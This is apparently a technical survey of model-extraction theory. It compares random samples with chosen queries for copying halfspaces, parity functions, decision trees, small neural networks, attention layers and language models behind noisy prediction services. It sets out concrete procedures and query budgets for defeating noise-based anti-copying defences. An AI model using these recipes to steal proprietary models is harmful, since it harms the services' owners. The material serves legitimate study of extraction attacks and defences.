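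The text is also wrong to have the copier reduce σ̂ after a failed attempt. A failure means that σ̂ was too small, so the copier has to increase it. Reducing it would raise the minimum length and lower the number of samples, making another failure more likely. A sensible procedure starts with σ̂ = 1/√d and doubles it after each failure. Each doubling quadruples m, so the failed attempts together use at most a third as many queries as the final one.

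### When the noise is lopsided

The proof assumes that draws spread equally in every direction, but the 2014 defence learns a general covariance matrix Σ. The probability of an answer then becomes

P(+1) = Φ(⟨μ, x⟩ / √(xᵀΣx))

where xᵀΣx is the variance of the score. Two mirror-image inputs are still equally far from the boundary, but they may no longer have the same variance, and then their sideways contributions do not cancel.

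The problem appears with just two features. Let μ = (1, 0), and let the server draw w = (1 + τξ, τξ), where ξ is a standard normal variable and τ sets the amount of noise. The same random error now affects both coordinates. For the input (0.71, 0.71), the two errors add up, and with τ = 1 the server answers correctly only 69% of the time. For the mirror image (0.71, −0.71), the errors cancel and the server is always right. The second input therefore contributes more to the average than the first. Over all directions, the expected average points about 15 degrees away from μ, a geometric error of about 0.26 that more samples cannot reduce.

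The bias depends on the amount of noise. With τ = 0.125, the expected average is less than one degree off, a geometric error of about 0.016. That hardly matters to a copier who wants an error of 0.1, but averaging could not bring the error down to 0.001. Unequal spread does not cause bias by itself. If the errors in w along μ are uncorrelated with the sideways errors, mirror-image inputs have the same variance and averaging still finds μ.

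When discussing constant flipping, Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that averaging stops working under "bounded noise", where the flip probability can vary freely between inputs as long as it stays below some ρ < 1/2. Their own attack succeeds against a varying flip probability because, with equal spread, it depends only on the distance to the boundary.

An operator could exploit this limit deliberately. Suppose the server flips 40% of its answers when the first two features have the same sign and none when they have opposite signs, and that μ points along the first feature. The averaging estimate would then be about 34 degrees off. A copier who repeats each query 2,280 times and takes the majority would still succeed, because no flip probability exceeds 40%. The 2014 defence has the opposite effect, stopping voting but not averaging.

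### Fitting the noise as part of the model

A passive copier who knows how the server generates its noise can do better than averaging by fitting the probit model. With equal spread and inputs of length 1, the copier finds the vector β that makes the observed answers most probable by maximising the sum of ln Φ(y⟨β, x⟩) over all the labelled samples. The sum is concave in β, so it has no false peaks and standard software can maximise it. This β estimates μ/σ. Its direction gives the boundary and its length gives the amount of noise, so the copier needs neither a guess σ̂ nor a length test. In the example with 64 features and σ = 0.125, the usual large-sample formula gives about 13,000 samples for an error of 0.1, compared with 20,000 for averaging.

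For a general covariance Σ, the copier also has to fit Σ, using the probability formula that contains √(xᵀΣx). Fitting the simpler model would generally leave a bias, because it treats mirror-image inputs as equally noisy. With 64 features, Σ has 2,080 separate entries, so the copier may need many more samples, and the function to maximise may have several peaks.

Random samples still contain enough information to find the boundary in this case, because the truthful answer is still the more likely one for every input off the boundary, whatever Σ is. With enough random samples, the halfspace that disagrees with the fewest answers will therefore be close to μ, even if the noise is lopsided. Searching for that halfspace directly can take an impractical amount of computing when there are many features, so a copier would try the probit fit first.

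## Theory: how much choosing the queries can still save

Averaging over random samples finds the boundary even when the server concentrates its noise there, but the searches Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried against the same defence do not. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) describes a similar puzzle in ordinary data labelling. Active methods have often needed far fewer labels than passive ones, but in many applications they gave no benefit, and in some they did worse. Either no active learner could have helped in those cases, or people were using the wrong ones. Lower bounds can distinguish these explanations because they limit how well any strategy can do.

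### Bounds that allow any kind of noise

Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote two general bounds from Hanneke's work. Let ν be the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve against the labels the learner receives. If a server holds a halfspace and flips some of its answers, ν is the average flip probability, because even a perfect copy disagrees with the flipped answers. Let ε, for now, be the excess error, meaning how much more often the copy disagrees with the received labels than the best model does. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a halfspace with d features are:

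- A passive learner needs (ν + ε)d/ε² labels. This many are always enough, and for some distributions no passive learner can manage with fewer.
- An active learner needs at least ν²d/ε² labels for some distributions.

With 64 features, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the passive figure is 70,400 labels and the active one 6,400, a ratio of 11. At ν = 0.4, the figures are 262,400 and 102,400, and the ratio falls to 2.6.

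For small ε the ratio is about 1/ν. To see why, suppose all the noise falls on d points that make up a fraction 2ν of the inputs, and that the labels there are almost coin tosses. The learner has to find the more frequent label at each of these points. An active learner can send all its queries there, while only a fraction 2ν of a passive learner's samples land on them. As ν grows, more of the random samples become useful, so choosing the queries saves less.

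These bounds are for the worst possible noise at a given ν, and neither defence discussed so far produces noise nearly that bad. Under constant flipping at ρ = 0.4, a geometric error of 0.0001 corresponds to an excess error of about 6 in a million, for which the active formula gives about 250 billion labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reached that error with 36,546 queries using the noise-tolerant search of Chen and colleagues. The formulas also give far more labels than necessary when the noise is near the boundary. With σ = 0.125, a copy with geometric error 0.1 disagrees with the original on 3% of random inputs, but the server's answers to most of those are nearly random, so the excess error is only 0.16%. For that excess error, the formulas give 1.6 million labels for active learning and over 6 million for passive learning, while plain averaging needs 20,000.

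### The disagreement coefficient

The 6,400 labels in the first example are a lower bound, and known active algorithms may need many more. Hanneke's book concentrates on disagreement-based learning, which it credits to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994). Suppose a learner has a few labelled points in a plane and assumes that a straight line separates the two classes. If every line that fits the labels puts a new point on the same side, that point's label is already determined. The learner therefore requests a label only if those lines disagree about the point. With noisy labels, the learner discards a line only once the evidence against it is statistically convincing.

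How much this saves depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the learner improves. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures this. *Active Learning* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010) attributes it to a 2007 proposal by Hanneke. Its definition uses all the models that differ from the best one on at most a share r of inputs, and the share of inputs on which at least two of these models disagree. θ is the largest ratio of that second share to r, over all r above the target error.

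For a threshold on a line with evenly spread inputs, the models within r of the best one have thresholds up to r away on either side. They disagree on a stretch of length 2r, so θ = 2. For a halfspace through the origin with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, θ is about √(2πd), or about 20 with 64 features. In Dasgupta's example of a hidden arc on a circle, every input lies on some possible arc, so the region of disagreement is the whole circle and θ is about 1/ε.

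If θ is constant and the labels are truthful, Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz show, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. With noise, the upper bound that Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote is θ times the lower bound. (At ν = 0 their formula would give no labels at all. A fuller version in Mohri's lecture, for one particular algorithm, is θ(d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²), again without smaller logarithmic factors.)

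In the example with ν = 0.1, multiplying 6,400 by 20 gives 128,000, more than the 70,400 for passive learning, so the bound for disagreement-based learning does not guarantee a saving here. The method would not necessarily do worse in practice. According to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), Balcan and colleagues' algorithm, the first of this kind for arbitrary noise, provably never has a much worse rate than passive learning.

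### Noise that approaches a coin toss

More useful bounds need an assumption about where the noise is. The usual one, the Tsybakov condition, describes how fast the answers become reliable as inputs move away from the boundary. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, state a version for a single feature with a threshold at t:

c|x − t|^(κ−1) ≤ |P(+1) − 1/2| ≤ C|x − t|^(κ−1)

The constants c and C set the overall amount of noise, and κ sets its shape. At κ = 1, the probability of a +1 answer jumps at the threshold, as it does under constant flipping. At κ = 2, the gap between that probability and one half grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold. Castro and Nowak consider this the most likely case in practice, because small measurement errors in the features smooth out any jump. The probit form of the boundary defence also has κ = 2. For larger κ, the answers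 stay close to coin tosses over a wider range around the threshold.

The paper proves that with n labels, the excess error of the best active learner falls as n^(−κ/(2κ−2)), and that of the best passive learner as n^(−κ/(2κ−1)). Reaching an excess error of ε therefore takes about ε^(−(2−2/κ)) labels with active learning and ε^(−(2−1/κ)) with passive learning, so choosing the queries saves a factor of ε^(−1/κ). The table gives the counts for ε = 0.001, ignoring constants.

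| κ | Gap from one half at distance a | Active | Passive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | about 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | proportional to a | 1,000 | 32,000 | 32 |
| 3 | proportional to a² | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 10 | proportional to a⁹ | 250,000 | 500,000 | 2 |

At κ = 2, the excess error is roughly the square of the distance between the true threshold and the copy's. To get within a distance ε of the true threshold, an active learner therefore needs about 1/ε² labels and a passive learner about 1/ε³. The active learner can put nearly all its queries at a distance of about ε, where the gap is proportional to ε and takes about 1/ε² answers to detect. Only a fraction ε of random samples land that close, so the passive learner needs about 1/ε times as many labels.

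However, averaging against the probit defence needs only 1/ε² random samples. This is fewer than Castro and Nowak's passive rate requires, because they assume almost nothing about the answers away from the threshold, so their passive learner cannot use distant samples to locate it. Averaging and fitting a probit model can both use every sample, because averaging relies on the symmetry of the probit noise and the fitted model relies on its exact formula. The large advantage of choosing queries at κ = 2 therefore applies to a copier who does not know what kind of noise the server adds.

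Castro and Nowak also treat boundaries that can bend in any smooth way. With d features and smoothness α, the denominator of the exponent in each rate grows by (d − 1)/α. For 64 features and α = 1, the excess error falls as n^(−2/65) for active learning and n^(−2/66) for passive learning, so either copier would need too many queries to make a useful copy. Halfspaces avoid this because d − 1 numbers determine the whole boundary.

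### A search that tolerates noise near the boundary

*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) presented an active learner that handles this kind of noise several years before the extraction experiments. In that paper, the labeler flips a label at distance a from the threshold with probability at most (1 − Ca^β)/2, so β corresponds to κ − 1. Yan and Chaudhuri later co-wrote the paper on model extraction.

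For a threshold on a line, the algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the threshold and repeats these steps:

1. The learner queries the points one quarter and three quarters of the way along the interval, over and over.
2. After each round, a statistical test checks whether the answers at either point show a clear majority. A majority of −1 at the first point means that the threshold lies to its right, and a majority of +1 at the other means that it lies to its left.
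3. When one test succeeds, the learner discards the outer quarter of the interval on that side and starts again with what is left.

An ordinary binary search gets stuck when its next query lies almost on the threshold. Here the learner tests two points, at least one of which is always a quarter of the interval or more from the threshold, and it can move on as soon as either test succeeds. With β = 1, each round needs about 16/9 times as many queries as the one before, so the whole search uses only about 2.3 times as many queries as its last round.

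Yan and colleagues prove that about ε^(−2β) queries are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that no active learner can do better in general. At β = 1, this is the same 1/ε² that Castro and Nowak found. The learner does not need to know β or C, because its tests take longer when the answers are noisier. The noise-tolerant search of Chen and colleagues failed because it weighs every answer by one assumed flip probability, and this algorithm avoids that problem. Yan and colleagues' algorithm sends the same points repeatedly, so it depends on the server drawing fresh noise each time.

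For several features, Yan and colleagues run this search along a grid of parallel lines and join the results, but when d = 64 the grid needs too many lines to be feasible. A halfspace can be extracted with far fewer searches. Starting from a rough estimate of the normal, a copier can take each of the 63 directions perpendicular to it and search along the circle through that direction and the estimate for the point where it crosses the boundary. These 63 points determine the boundary.

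The same paper considers sources that sometimes decline to answer. This protects the model less than giving false answers, though an operator might see it as a gentler defence than lying to customers. Suppose one server answers by coin toss with probability 1 − a at distance a from the threshold, and another refuses to answer with the same probability but never lies. Both withhold the same number of useful answers. To find the threshold to within ε, the copier needs about 1/ε² queries to the first server but only about 1/ε to the second, or a million against a thousand at ε = 0.001. The second server is easier to copy because refusals never mislead the copier, and a rising rate of refusals shows that the threshold is near.

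### The limit for any strategy against the probit defence

None of these papers includes a calculation of how few queries could be enough against the probit defence itself. The calculation below is original but uses only standard Fisher information theory. It assumes that the server's halfspaces are spread equally in every direction. As before, ε is the geometric error.

Fisher information measures how much an answer reveals about an unknown number. If the answers together carry information I, then in large samples no reliable estimate of the number can have a variance below 1/I. Consider an input x of length 1 at distance a from the boundary, and suppose the true normal tilts slightly towards x. The probability of a +1 answer changes by φ(a/σ)/σ per unit of tilt, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The answer itself has variance Φ(a/σ)(1 − Φ(a/σ)). One query therefore carries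 information

φ(a/σ)² / (σ² Φ(a/σ)(1 − Φ(a/σ)))

about the tilt in its own direction and none about tilts at right angles to it. The expression is largest at a = 0, where it equals 2/(πσ²).

A copier with n queries thus has at most 2n/(πσ²) of information in total, however cleverly each query depends on earlier answers. The copier has to divide it between the d − 1 directions in which the normal could be wrong. An equal division is best and leaves a variance of π(d − 1)σ²/(2n) in each direction. Adding up the d − 1 variances gives the squared geometric error, so the copier needs at least

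n ≈ (π/2)(d − 1)²σ²/ε²

queries. With 64 features, σ = 0.125 and ε = 0.1, that is about 9,700. Fitting a probit model to random inputs takes about 13,000, only a third more, and plain averaging takes about twice the minimum. At Amazon's price, the best possible choice of queries would save a copier who fits the model 34 cents.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise, with 64 features and ε = 0.1. The figures in the first row are rougher estimates than the others because the large-sample theory is less accurate for so few queries.

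| σ | Minimum for any strategy | Probit fit on random inputs | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 600 | 2,300 | 10,700 |
| 0.0625 | 2,400 | 5,000 | 12,600 |
| 0.125 | 9,700 | 13,000 | 20,100 |
| 0.25 | 39,000 | 43,000 | 50,300 |
| 0.5 | 156,000 | 162,000 | 171,000 |

The value of choosing queries depends on how the noise σ compares with 1/√d, the typical distance of a random input from the boundary, which is 0.125 here. If σ is at least this large, most random inputs fall in the noisy zone, where answers carry the most information, so a copier gains little by aiming for that zone. If σ is much smaller, few random inputs land there, and choosing queries can still save a lot. With σ = 0.001 and a target error of 0.001, the minimum is about 6,200 queries, which cost $0.62. With random inputs, a probit fit would take about 700,000 queries ($70) and averaging would take about 100 million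 ($10,000). At this noise level, the server would flip only about one in 400 answers to random inputs.

All three columns grow as 1/ε², so at a given σ, choosing the queries reduces the number needed by a fixed factor, whatever the value of ε. No future algorithm can therefore restore the log(1/ε) growth that active learning has against a truthful server. The defence removes only this advantage, and a copier who can choose queries is never worse off than one who cannot, because they can always choose at random.

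### Why the searches failed

According to the formula, the most informative inputs are on the boundary, where the server is equally likely to give either answer. The failed searches therefore queried good inputs but made poor use of the replies, because they were designed to establish the correct answer to each query, which is almost impossible there. A copier can instead measure how often the server answers +1 and use that frequency to estimate how far the boundary has tilted.

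With σ = 0.125 again, the copier can divide 9,700 queries equally between 63 directions, giving 154 each. If its current boundary is right, the server answers +1 to inputs on that boundary half the time. If the true normal tilts by 0.0126 towards one of these inputs, the server answers +1 to it 54% of the time. The frequency over 154 answers is typically off by four percentage points, so the copier can measure each tilt to within about 0.0126 without needing any single vote to be right. Errors of that size in 63 directions combine to a geometric error of 0.1.

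A practical version would begin with a few thousand random inputs and a probit fit, which gives a rough normal and an estimate of σ. The copier would then query inputs at right angles to the current estimate of the normal, taking each such direction in turn, and refit the model to all the answers as they arrive. In large samples this comes close to the minimum. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not try this. Their evidence concerns two published searches, both built for servers with no noise or with a constant flip probability, so it supports a conclusion about those algorithms rather than about active learning.

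Other work on active learning had already linked such failures to particular algorithms. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) constructs noise that easily causes failure in learners that always query the inputs they are least certain about, and proves that a different active algorithm avoids this failure. According to Mohri's lecture, querying points close to the boundary is often effective in experiments but has no theoretical guarantee.

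### When the noise can follow any pattern

The probit calculation assumes that the copier knows the form of the noise. If the noise can follow any pattern, inventing inputs may save far fewer labels. Without noise, inventing inputs can cut the number of labels from about 1/ε to log(1/ε), as in Dasgupta's hidden-arc example. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, show the same saving over pool-based learning for straight boundaries in two dimensions, but leave noisy answers to future work.

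Feldman (2008), in *On the Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, studied agnostic learning, in which labels may differ from the best model's predictions in any way. Feldman proved that if a learner with membership queries (another name for query synthesis) can agnostically learn a class of models under every input distribution, then so can a learner with only random examples.

A learner with random examples can imitate the server. It draws a large sample and runs the query-choosing algorithm on it, answering each query with the input's label if the input is in the sample and with −1 otherwise. A real server could give the same answers, since the labels may follow any pattern, so the algorithm has to find a model that fits the sample almost as well as possible. If the sample is large enough, the model will also do well on new inputs. Queries about inputs outside the sample don't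 help, because their answers need not be related to the labels of the inputs on which the model is judged.

The theorem makes two assumptions that a copier can often avoid. It requires the learner to succeed under every input distribution, but someone copying a halfspace to within a small geometric error can draw directions evenly from a sphere. It also allows any pattern of wrong answers, but the probit defence produces one known pattern with a few unknown parameters. In this theorem, "learnable" means learnable with a polynomial amount of data and computing time. A learner with random examples may still need many more answers than one with queries, so the theorem does not contradict the savings calculated above.

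The result changes when the input distribution is fixed. For uniformly distributed bit strings, Feldman gives a class that can be learned with queries but is computationally too hard to learn from random examples, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse). *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) finds that choosing queries also helps with halfspaces, again with arbitrary noise, when inputs come from a known bell-shaped distribution. Its algorithm needs on the order of min(1/p, 1/ε) + d queries, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the share of inputs with the rarer answer. For a boundary through the origin, p is one half, so the count is close to d.

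That count can fall below the lower bound of ν²d/ε² because the algorithm has a weaker guarantee. Its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, plus ε, instead of within ε of the best. If the server flips one answer in a thousand, a copy with a few times that error is still good. Against the probit defence with σ = 0.125, where ν is 25% on random inputs, even a factor of two would allow an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

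## Theory: models that random samples cannot copy efficiently

The counts so far measure how many answers a copier needs. The copier must also compute a model from those answers, which for some models is the hard part, even when the answers contain all the necessary information. For halfspaces, this calculation is easy. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that each truthful label gives one linear inequality in the unknown weights. Standard linear programming methods then find a halfspace that fits the labels in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features.

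### Parity with flipped answers

A parity model adds up a hidden subset of its n input bits and answers 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. If the server returns the model's true answers, each random sample gives a linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per input bit marking whether that bit is in the subset. Slightly more than n random samples are enough to find the subset by Gaussian elimination.

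Constant flipping makes the same problem very hard. With 256 bits and ρ = 0.1, a thousand random labels cost ten cents and almost certainly identify the subset, because the true one will match about 900 of them and no other is likely to match even 850. But finding it by exhaustive search means checking about 10^77 subsets. Elimination fails too, because it adds samples together and every addition brings in more flips. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that a sum of s labels is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ρ)^s. Elimination on 256 bits adds up about 128 labels at a time, so the probability that its result is right is only about 2 × 10^-13 above ½.

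Their own algorithm adds up far fewer labels but collects far more samples:

1. The copier cuts each input into blocks of b bits and groups the samples by the contents of the last block.
2. Within each group, the copier adds one sample to all the others. The matching bits cancel, which leaves zeros in the last block.
3. The copier does the same for the other blocks until only the first is left. Each round doubles the number of labels in a sum.
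4. Among the results, the copier looks for the input 1000…0. Its summed label is a vote on whether the first bit belongs to the subset.

The copier repeats this with new samples until one answer has a clear majority, and finds the other bits in the same way. Smaller blocks need fewer samples per round but more rounds, which makes the sums noisier. With the best block size, the method takes 2^(O(n/log n)) samples and steps, only slightly better than trying all 2^n subsets. For 256 bits at ρ = 0.1, this basic version would need around 10^21 labels. No one has found a polynomial-time method, and many results in learning theory rely on the assumption that none exists, known as the learning-parity-with-noise assumption.

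### Recovering parity with chosen queries

A copier who can choose inputs can submit a string with a single 1. The truthful answer shows whether that bit belongs to the subset. If the server flips answers afresh each time, the copier can repeat the query and take the majority answer. If the server stores its answers, some will be permanently wrong, and the copier needs an idea that Goldreich and Levin introduced in cryptography. The copier submits a random string, then the same string with one bit reversed. The two truthful answers differ exactly when that bit is in the subset. Each new random string brings new flips, so a majority vote over many pairs shows whether the bit is in the subset.

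Suppose each input has four bits and the hidden subset contains the first and third. The server has stored wrong answers for 1000 and 0110. A copier who submits 1000 always gets 0, which wrongly suggests that the first bit is outside the subset. The table shows the eight pairs that test the first bit.

| String | Answer | First bit reversed | Answer | Do the answers differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
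| 0000 | 0 | 1000 | 0 (flipped) | no |
| 0001 | 0 | 1001 | 1 | yes |
| 0010 | 1 | 1010 | 0 | yes |
| 0011 | 1 | 1011 | 0 | yes |
| 0100 | 0 | 1100 | 1 | yes |
| 0101 | 0 | 1101 | 1 | yes |
| 0110 | 0 (flipped) | 1110 | 0 | no |
| 0111 | 1 | 1111 | 0 | yes |

Six of the eight pairs differ, so the copier correctly puts the first bit in the subset. The votes on the other three bits are also correct, by six to two.

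A pair of queries misleads the copier only if the server flipped exactly one of the two answers. This has probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), which is 18% at ρ = 0.1 and stays below one half for any ρ below one half. With 256 bits, the copier can reach 99% confidence by submitting 50 random strings and, for each string, the 256 variants that differ from it in one bit. That makes 12,850 queries, which cost $1.29 at Amazon's price.

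None of these queries depends on an earlier answer, so the copier could write the whole list in advance. They have an advantage over random samples because they are closely related to one another, which independent random strings of 256 bits practically never are. This advantage also depends on the distribution of the random samples. If each answer had fresh noise, independent random strings with a single 1 in each would reveal the subset too.

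Flipping answers at a constant rate did little to prevent the copying of a halfspace. With a parity model, as far as anyone knows, it does stop a copier who has only uniformly random samples, but it fails against one who chooses the queries.

### Learners that use only averages

Kearns's statistical-query model helps explain why flipped labels do so much more damage to parity. In this model, the learner names a property of a labelled input, such as "the first two bits are equal and the label is 1", and is told what share of inputs have that property, to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual samples. A copier can estimate such a share from about 1/τ² random samples. A class counts as learnable if the number of requests and 1/τ are both polynomial.

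Any class learnable in this way stays learnable from random samples under constant flipping, and Kearns's proof shows how to correct the averages. Let P be the share of inputs that have the property with their true label, and let S be P plus the share that would have it with the opposite label. The copier can calculate S without knowing any labels, by trying both on each input. Under constant flipping, the observed share is

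N = (1 − ρ)P + ρ(S − P)

and therefore P = (N − ρS)/(1 − 2ρ). The division magnifies any error in N, hence the usual factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)² in the number of samples.

Halfspaces with evenly spread inputs qualify because the averaging learner needs only the average of the label times each of the d input coordinates. For parity, these averages contain no information unless the subset is a single bit, because otherwise no individual bit is correlated with the answer.

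More complicated properties don't help. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a single property can correlate noticeably with only a few of the 2^n candidates. For the others, the share of examples with that property is almost the same as if the labels were coin tosses. Blum and colleagues quote a theorem that, for classes containing D uncorrelated functions, either the number of requests or 1/τ must be at least ½D^(1/3). For parity on 256 bits, that is about 2 × 10^25.

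The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only statistical-query learners, which use averages rather than individual examples. Gaussian elimination does not work this way, and it solves parity easily when the labels are truthful. Even when some labels are flipped, the algorithm of Blum and colleagues runs in polynomial time if the subset lies within the first log n × log log n bits, a case that no statistical-query learner can solve in polynomial time. The claim that noisy parity is hard for every algorithm is still an assumption.

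### Decision trees and lists of rules

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. With bits and answers written as +1 and −1, a parity is a product of bits, and any tree is a weighted sum of parities. For example, a tree that answers x₂ when x₁ = +1 and x₃ when x₁ = −1 equals

½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃

The weight of a parity is the average of the parity multiplied by the tree's answer, so a copier can estimate any single weight from random samples. But there are 2^n parities, and the copier doesn't know which ones to test.

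Kushilevitz and Mansour solve this problem with queries. Their algorithm splits the parities into those that include the first bit and those that do not, and estimates the total squared weight in each group. It drops any group with a negligible total and splits the rest on the next bit. The squared weights add up to 1, so at most 100 groups can have a total of 0.01 or more after each split, which keeps the search small. To estimate a group's total after k splits, the copier needs pairs of inputs whose first k bits are chosen independently at random and whose other bits match, and independent samples almost never contain such pairs.

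For a tree with s leaves, the parities with weights below ε/s together affect at most a fraction ε of the answers to random inputs. The running time is therefore polynomial in n, s and 1/ε. Flipping answers at a constant rate ρ only shrinks the average product of two answers by a factor of (1 − 2ρ)², which the copier can correct.

No one knows a polynomial-time method for learning trees from random samples alone. Servedio compares samples with queries using models that depend on only k of n features, which can be written as trees with at most 2^k leaves. For random samples from arbitrary input distributions, no known method is faster than checking every set of k features, and with 100 features and k = 10 there are 17 trillion sets. With queries, a copier can start from two inputs that get different answers and query an input halfway between them, which matches the first on half of the differing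 features and the second on the rest. The new answer must differ from at least one of the original two, so the copier keeps that pair and repeats. This finds a feature that matters in about seven queries.

Lists of rules show a similar gap. For example, a model might flag a payment if it is large and foreign, or if it is urgent and the account is new. Starting from any flagged payment, the copier switches off one feature at a time and keeps each change that leaves the flag on. The features that remain form one complete rule. Random samples still help by supplying flagged payments that the copier's rules do not yet cover. Servedio explains that learning such lists from random samples alone is essentially no easier than learning lists whose rules may also require a feature to be absent. The fastest known method for the latter takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n. These comparisons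 are between known algorithms, and a better method for random samples may exist.

### Small neural networks

*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound for statistical-query learners, which use averages, on neural networks with one layer of k ReLU units and Gaussian inputs. The bound is d^(Ω(k)), so the exponent grows in proportion to the number of units. It applies when output weights may be positive or negative, so that units can cancel each other out. If all the output weights are positive, the same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for k up to about √(log d). As with parity, the bound does not rule out a fast method of some other kind.

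Queries make the problem tractable. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every network of this kind, again with Gaussian inputs, provided the server returns numerical outputs. Queries help because the output along any straight line is a series of straight segments that bends wherever a unit switches on or off. By querying points along the line, a copier can locate a bend and work out the unit's weights from the change in slope. Independent random inputs almost never give three points on one line. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) covers many networks with two hidden layers, as long as the weights avoid certain special arrangements.

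*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives a similar result for attention, the component of a language model that weighs the tokens (words or word fragments) of a text against one another. An attention layer has H heads, each with its own weights, and the server returns only the sum of their outputs. The copier submits one altered token followed by m copies of another token. Each head then contributes a term of the form cr/(m + r), where c and r depend on its weights. The outputs for 2H different values of m are enough to separate the terms.

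The copier needs 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries in total. For 8 heads and tokens of 64 numbers each, that is 131,057, or about four per unknown weight. The copier picks the query directions at random and can send all the queries before seeing any answers. For random samples, Kim and Kim cite a method with running time (dN)^(O(H³)) for texts of N tokens. They caution that the query and sample counts are not directly comparable, because that method is given more of the output and is designed only to make approximate predictions.

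Their algorithm assumes exact outputs, so it is vulnerable to output randomisation. If every output is slightly off, the error in the weights can be larger than the error in the outputs by a constant factor. This factor depends on the model and the queries, and the paper shows that it has no general limit.

Choosing queries can also work less well than collecting random samples. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) points out that some simple classes are hard to learn from queries alone, such as models that output +1 on a single secret n-bit string and −1 on everything else. Finding the string by guessing takes about 2^n queries, whereas a sample of customers' inputs would contain it if it appeared often enough to matter.

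### Language models

For language models, random samples are texts the model has written, such as those in bought conversation logs. In a conditional query, the copier chooses the beginning of a text and receives a random continuation.

A model could write 256 random bits followed by the parity of a hidden subset of them, with the last bit wrong 10% of the time. Each text is one noisy random sample, so someone trying to copy the model from these texts alone faces the hard problem described above. If they can choose the first 256 bits, they can get a noisy answer for any string. A hidden Markov model, an early kind of language model that moves between a limited number of hidden states as it writes, can produce such texts by tracking its position and the running parity.

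Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that conditional queries are enough to copy any hidden Markov model in polynomial time. Their proof uses a table with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation given that beginning. In a model of rank S, every row is a weighted sum of S basic rows, and a hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S. The copier estimates a set of basic rows and how they change when the text grows by one token. Small errors could compound with every token, so the copy limits them by solving an optimisation problem at each step. Kakade and colleagues had earlier introduced conditional queries and solved the problem for a restricted group of models.

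Real language models do not have low rank in this sense. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that the likely continuations of different beginnings barely overlap, so their rows cannot be sums of one another. Earlier that year, in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, they had found that the table does have approximately low rank for a wide range of modern models if its entries are logits, which are logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant. They could generate a reply to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts.

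The later paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for copying such models with queries that return the logits of the next token. Texts alone would not be enough in general, because even models of logit rank 2 can encode noisy parity. The algorithm's guarantee requires the approximation error to fall as a large power of the rank d, but for OLMo2-1b, a small open model, the error fell only as about d^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error requires about a thousand times the rank. In a test on a tiny model trained on children's stories, a simplified version of the algorithm with rank 4,000 produced readable but odd sentences.

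Whether random samples are enough can also depend on how much of each text the copier sees. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, study models that generate a sequence of bits, where a weighted sum of the last d bits sets the probability of the next. A copier that sees every bit can learn the model in polynomial time, because each step is another example of the same rule. If it sees only the starting text and the final bit, no polynomial-time method works for the whole class, provided the parity assumption holds. The difficulty is mostly computational, since for sequences of d² steps, hiding the intermediate bits raises the number of samples needed only from about d/ε to about d²/ε. A service that hid its model's intermediate reasoning would withhold the more useful kind of sample.

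### Whether trained models are this hard

For parity, a typical subset is as hard to copy as the worst one. A copier with a fast method for most subsets could use it on any subset by adding a random parity of their own to the labels and subtracting it from the result. So parity is not hard only in worst cases, which might differ from the models companies sell.

The objection is stronger for trained models. Developers usually train them by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights according to averages over batches of examples. If those examples were random labelled samples, a method based on averages has already found the model in a practical amount of time. A copier with enough inputs of the same kind can have the server label them, run similar training and expect a copy of similar accuracy. Constant flipping would only raise the number of samples needed. By the same reasoning, ordinary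 training would almost certainly never have found a parity over 256 random bits.

However, the copier may lack something the original developer had. Golowich and colleagues note that developers increasingly train on data that are not independent random samples, such as text generated during reinforcement learning or examples presented in a deliberate order. A copier may also have different inputs or see only final answers. Programmers can also write a parity-like rule, such as a checksum, into a service by hand, in which case the rule did not have to be learned through training.

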